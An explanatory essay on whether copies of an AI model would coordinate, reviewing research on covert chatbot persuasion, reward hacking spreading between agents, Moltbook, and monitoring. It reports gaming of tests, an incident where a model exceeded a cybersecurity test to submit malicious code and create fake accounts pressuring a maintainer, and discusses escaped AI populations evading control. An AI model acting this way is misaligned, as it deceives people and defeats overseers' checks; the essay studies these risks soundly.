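A person must receive a message before accepting it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) covers both steps in its comparison of chatbots with ordinary campaigning. Extra agents can help deliver a message to more people, but whether each person accepts it depends on the quality of the conversation.

Chatbots do well at the second step. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven leading models in two survey experiments with 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. But participants in such experiments have agreed to discuss a topic the researchers chose, so they are guaranteed to receive the message.

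Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured both steps in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for everyday tasks, first for four weeks without persuasion and then for eight more. In one group, the chatbot then argued against each person's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the topic fitted naturally into a conversation. The other groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

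Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). The open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive measure that combined three questions, the covert effect was barely statistically significant and about a tenth the size of the open one.

The covert campaign failed partly because basic income rarely came up. It appeared in only about 3.4% of the targets' 92,308 conversations with the chatbot. Forty percent of the targets never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added a news story and suggested topics to create more openings. Running more copies of the chatbot would not have reached these people, because they decided what to talk about.

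Delivery explains only part of the difference, though. One sustained argument also changed opinion far more than several passing mentions. Among people whom the covert messages reached, opinion moved about a fifth as far as after the open conversation. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but Velez and colleagues found no larger effect on them. A covert conversation typically contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one.

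The comparison somewhat favors the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately. In a separate test on attitudes to social media, 60% of the effect of a persuasive conversation remained after three weeks. If the effect of the open conversation about basic income faded at the same rate, it would still be about six times that of the covert campaign.

A company with many users might still gain from covert persuasion. A shift of 1 point among 100 million users would be a million votes. Winning that many through open conversations would take nearly 5 million of them. But the company would risk losing users, since the targets in the experiment rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. The advantage here comes from the size of the audience, so a rival with just as many AI copies but few users could not do the same.

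### Would copies take the same side?

If the other copies defend, the attackers outnumber them only if more than half of all copies join the attack.

There are three main reasons to expect copies of an AI agent to act as one side. First, they have the same weights, the numbers set by training, so any hostile aim that training produced would be present in all of them. Second, they reason alike, so one copy can predict what another would do in its place, and they might act together without exchanging messages that people could read. Third, they can easily share their working notes. Human conspirators have none of these advantages, and they also risk losing their careers and families.

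On the other hand, copies work for different owners, with different instructions and information. Two copies that negotiate the price of a house, one for the buyer and one for the seller, have the same weights but work toward opposite outcomes. If training has taught a model to serve its user, its copies share that aim but serve different people. Developers can also use some copies to watch others. A plot among copies would then have to include the watchers, and one copy reporting it might be enough to end it.

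Much of this disagreement is about whether a copy's aims come mainly from its weights or from its situation. The persuasion experiment is a small example of how much the situation can matter. The same two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, argued for basic income with its opponents and against it with its supporters, and only their instructions differed.

This means identical weights are not enough to put copies on the same side. If models had strong aims of their own, though, copies that disagree about basic income when told to might still agree about something that training had made important to them.

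### How cheating spread between agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Vaid tested how one agent's misbehavior affects others. Vaid preregistered the 17 experiments, fixing the methods and predictions in advance. Most of them used copies of a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

Each agent received a programming problem with an error in one of its automatic tests, so correct code always failed. Agents were instructed not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it broke these instructions to pass the faulty test. In most of the experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions.

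What an agent had seen made a large difference to how often it cheated:

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labeled as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat after review by another AI agent, which nearly always rejected it | 34% |

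These figures come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little, but the jump from 4% to 94% is too large to dismiss. Adding one sentence to the instructions, saying that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests, also led 30 of 68 agents to cheat without having seen anyone else do it, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence.

Of the 68 copies that read the sentence, 38 stayed honest. Copies of a model generate text partly at random, so they can make different decisions even with the same weights and instructions. A copy that relied on all the others to reason as it did would often be wrong, at least in a case as evenly split as this one.

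Other models responded differently. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 17% to 58% in gpt-5.6-terra, another OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and cites other research in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model did. Even so, a behavior that spreads among one company's agents may not spread to another's.

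Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbors. In each network, Vaid set one agent to always cheat and 64 to stay honest. Among the rest, the share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. One cheating agent could therefore influence many agents that never saw its work.

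### A habit or a plan

Agents can pick up cheating from one another in this way without sharing a plan or a goal. Each agent in the experiments was trying to pass its own test. None gave up its own success to help another, took on a separate role, or worked toward something only a group could achieve.

The habit also faded quickly in most cases. Of agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time if the first had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it had not. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Members of a conspiracy would have to keep their aim from one task to the next and pass it on to copies that had no memory of how it began.

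In this setting, recruitment had no effect, but a warning from one honest agent greatly reduced cheating. When the cheating agent sent its team a message in favor of the cheat, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 of 84 without the message. The honest agent's warning reduced the number to 18.

The experiments also support using copies to watch one another. In one, the reviewer was another copy of gpt-5.6-luna, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The same model often cheated as a worker, so its role affected its behavior more than any loyalty to its copies did. However, the faulty test was easy to notice, and the reviewer had no reason to protect the workers. A model with a hostile aim might behave differently in both roles.

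Bad habits could still help cause a disaster. If thousands of agents learned from a shared record that the system accepts unsafe work, they could all produce unsafe work at once, and people might have trouble telling the result from a coordinated attack. But people could stop the unsafe work by correcting the record, whereas to stop a shared plan they would also have to find the agents following it.

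### Moltbook's 1.5 million accounts

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, seemed at first to show a large AI population organizing itself. Accounts that claimed to be agents discussed their own consciousness, founded religions and published manifestos against humanity. The site soon had 1.5 million registered agents.

The security company Wiz then found a flaw that exposed the site's database. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, only 17,000 people owned those 1.5 million accounts, an average of 88 each. Anyone could register millions of accounts with a short program, and people could post while posing as agents. Gal Nagli of Wiz concluded that the site was "largely humans operating fleets of bots" (Fortune, 2026).

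Far fewer accounts were active. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, counted about 185,000, which had written more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) found a similar number, 175,036, over the site's first 61 days, but could not determine which accounts were autonomous, which took directions from a person and which a person operated. The number of independent agents is therefore unknown, but it can't have been anywhere near 1.5 million.

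Even the autonomous accounts followed their owners' wishes to some extent. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that people wrote the files that set each agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, though some gave their agents more freedom than others. As sides in a contest, Moltbook's agents were closer to 17,000 small groups, each with its own owner, than to one population with a common aim.

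*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) tried to separate autonomous accounts from human-directed ones by how regularly they posted. Most of the dramatic material, including the manifestos, came from accounts with strong signs of human prompting. The autonomous agents formed few relationships. When one commented on another's post, the other almost never reciprocated, and reciprocal exchanges were 23 times less common than in human social networks. About 86% of first contacts came from an agent coming across a new post rather than seeking out a particular agent.

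The agents on Moltbook had a public meeting place and many potential allies, but they mostly didn't engage with what the others said. This is only weak evidence about more capable agents, since these were early 2026 models with no task that required cooperation. The agents that built Cursor's browser worked together well because people had given them a common project and a structure for it.

### One agent posing as several people

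An AI agent can pose as many people. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went beyond a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and submitted malicious code to a real software project. It then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code, according to *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026). AISI found that no real-world harm resulted.

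*Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model took actions that affected real people or organizations in nine of the test's 43 runs. These runs are evidence that copies of one model, facing the same obstacle, can go wrong in related ways without contacting each other, but they are not evidence of a plan among the copies.

The fake accounts also show that an agent can benefit from appearing to be many people. A maintainer may give in to several users who all want the same change, because several independent people are less likely to be wrong or dishonest than one. Fake supporters are useful wherever people judge a claim by how many others seem to support it, as in product reviews, petitions and online discussions. They don't help with work that someone can check directly, such as a mathematical proof.

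Copies could make such support more convincing because each could maintain a separate identity all day. But the tactic works only until people stop treating accounts as evidence of independent opinions. Checking who is behind each account can expose it. When Wiz did this for Moltbook, it found 17,000 owners behind 1.5 million accounts.

### One flaw in every copy

Being alike might help copies act together, but it also means a trick that fools one may fool them all. An opponent with access to the model can practice on it in private.

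Suppose an opponent's method has a 10% chance of working against any particular model. If the population is a million copies of one model, the method has a 10% chance of defeating all of them. If the population is instead ten models with 100,000 copies each, and the method works or fails independently for each model, the average loss is the same, but the chance of losing every copy falls to 1 in 10 billion. However, the chance of losing at least one of the ten groups rises to 65%.

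Using a variety of models helps a side that needs only some of its agents to survive, such as an escaped population hiding on many servers. It can hurt a side that needs every agent to resist attack, such as a company whose agents all have access to the same secrets. An attacker who could get in by deceiving any one of ten models would have more chances than an attacker facing a single model.

A flaw in a shared platform can also affect all its agents at once. The database flaw that Wiz found on Moltbook exposed the access keys of all 1.5 million accounts, so one intruder could have taken control of every agent on the site. After the breach forced the site offline on January 31, the agents that had been posting on their own were the most dependent on people to return. *The Moltbook Illusion* reports that their owners had to notice the outage and log them in again.

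A countermeasure can likewise work on most copies at once. In one of Vaid's experiments, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing one teammate do so. That number fell to 12 after one warning from an honest agent and to 2 after two warnings. Warnings worked less well once the record had labeled the cheat as accepted. In that case, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

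Identical copies are also faster to repair. A developer that fixes a flaw can quickly replace every copy of the model. A hostile AI population that controlled its own servers could do the same, provided one of its members recognized the flaw.

Such a population could protect itself by using several models, since a more varied population is harder to defeat with a single method. But it would then lose much of what was supposed to unite it, because different models may not share an aim and are worse at predicting each other's decisions. The more varied the population, the more its members would have to negotiate and build trust, as human allies do.
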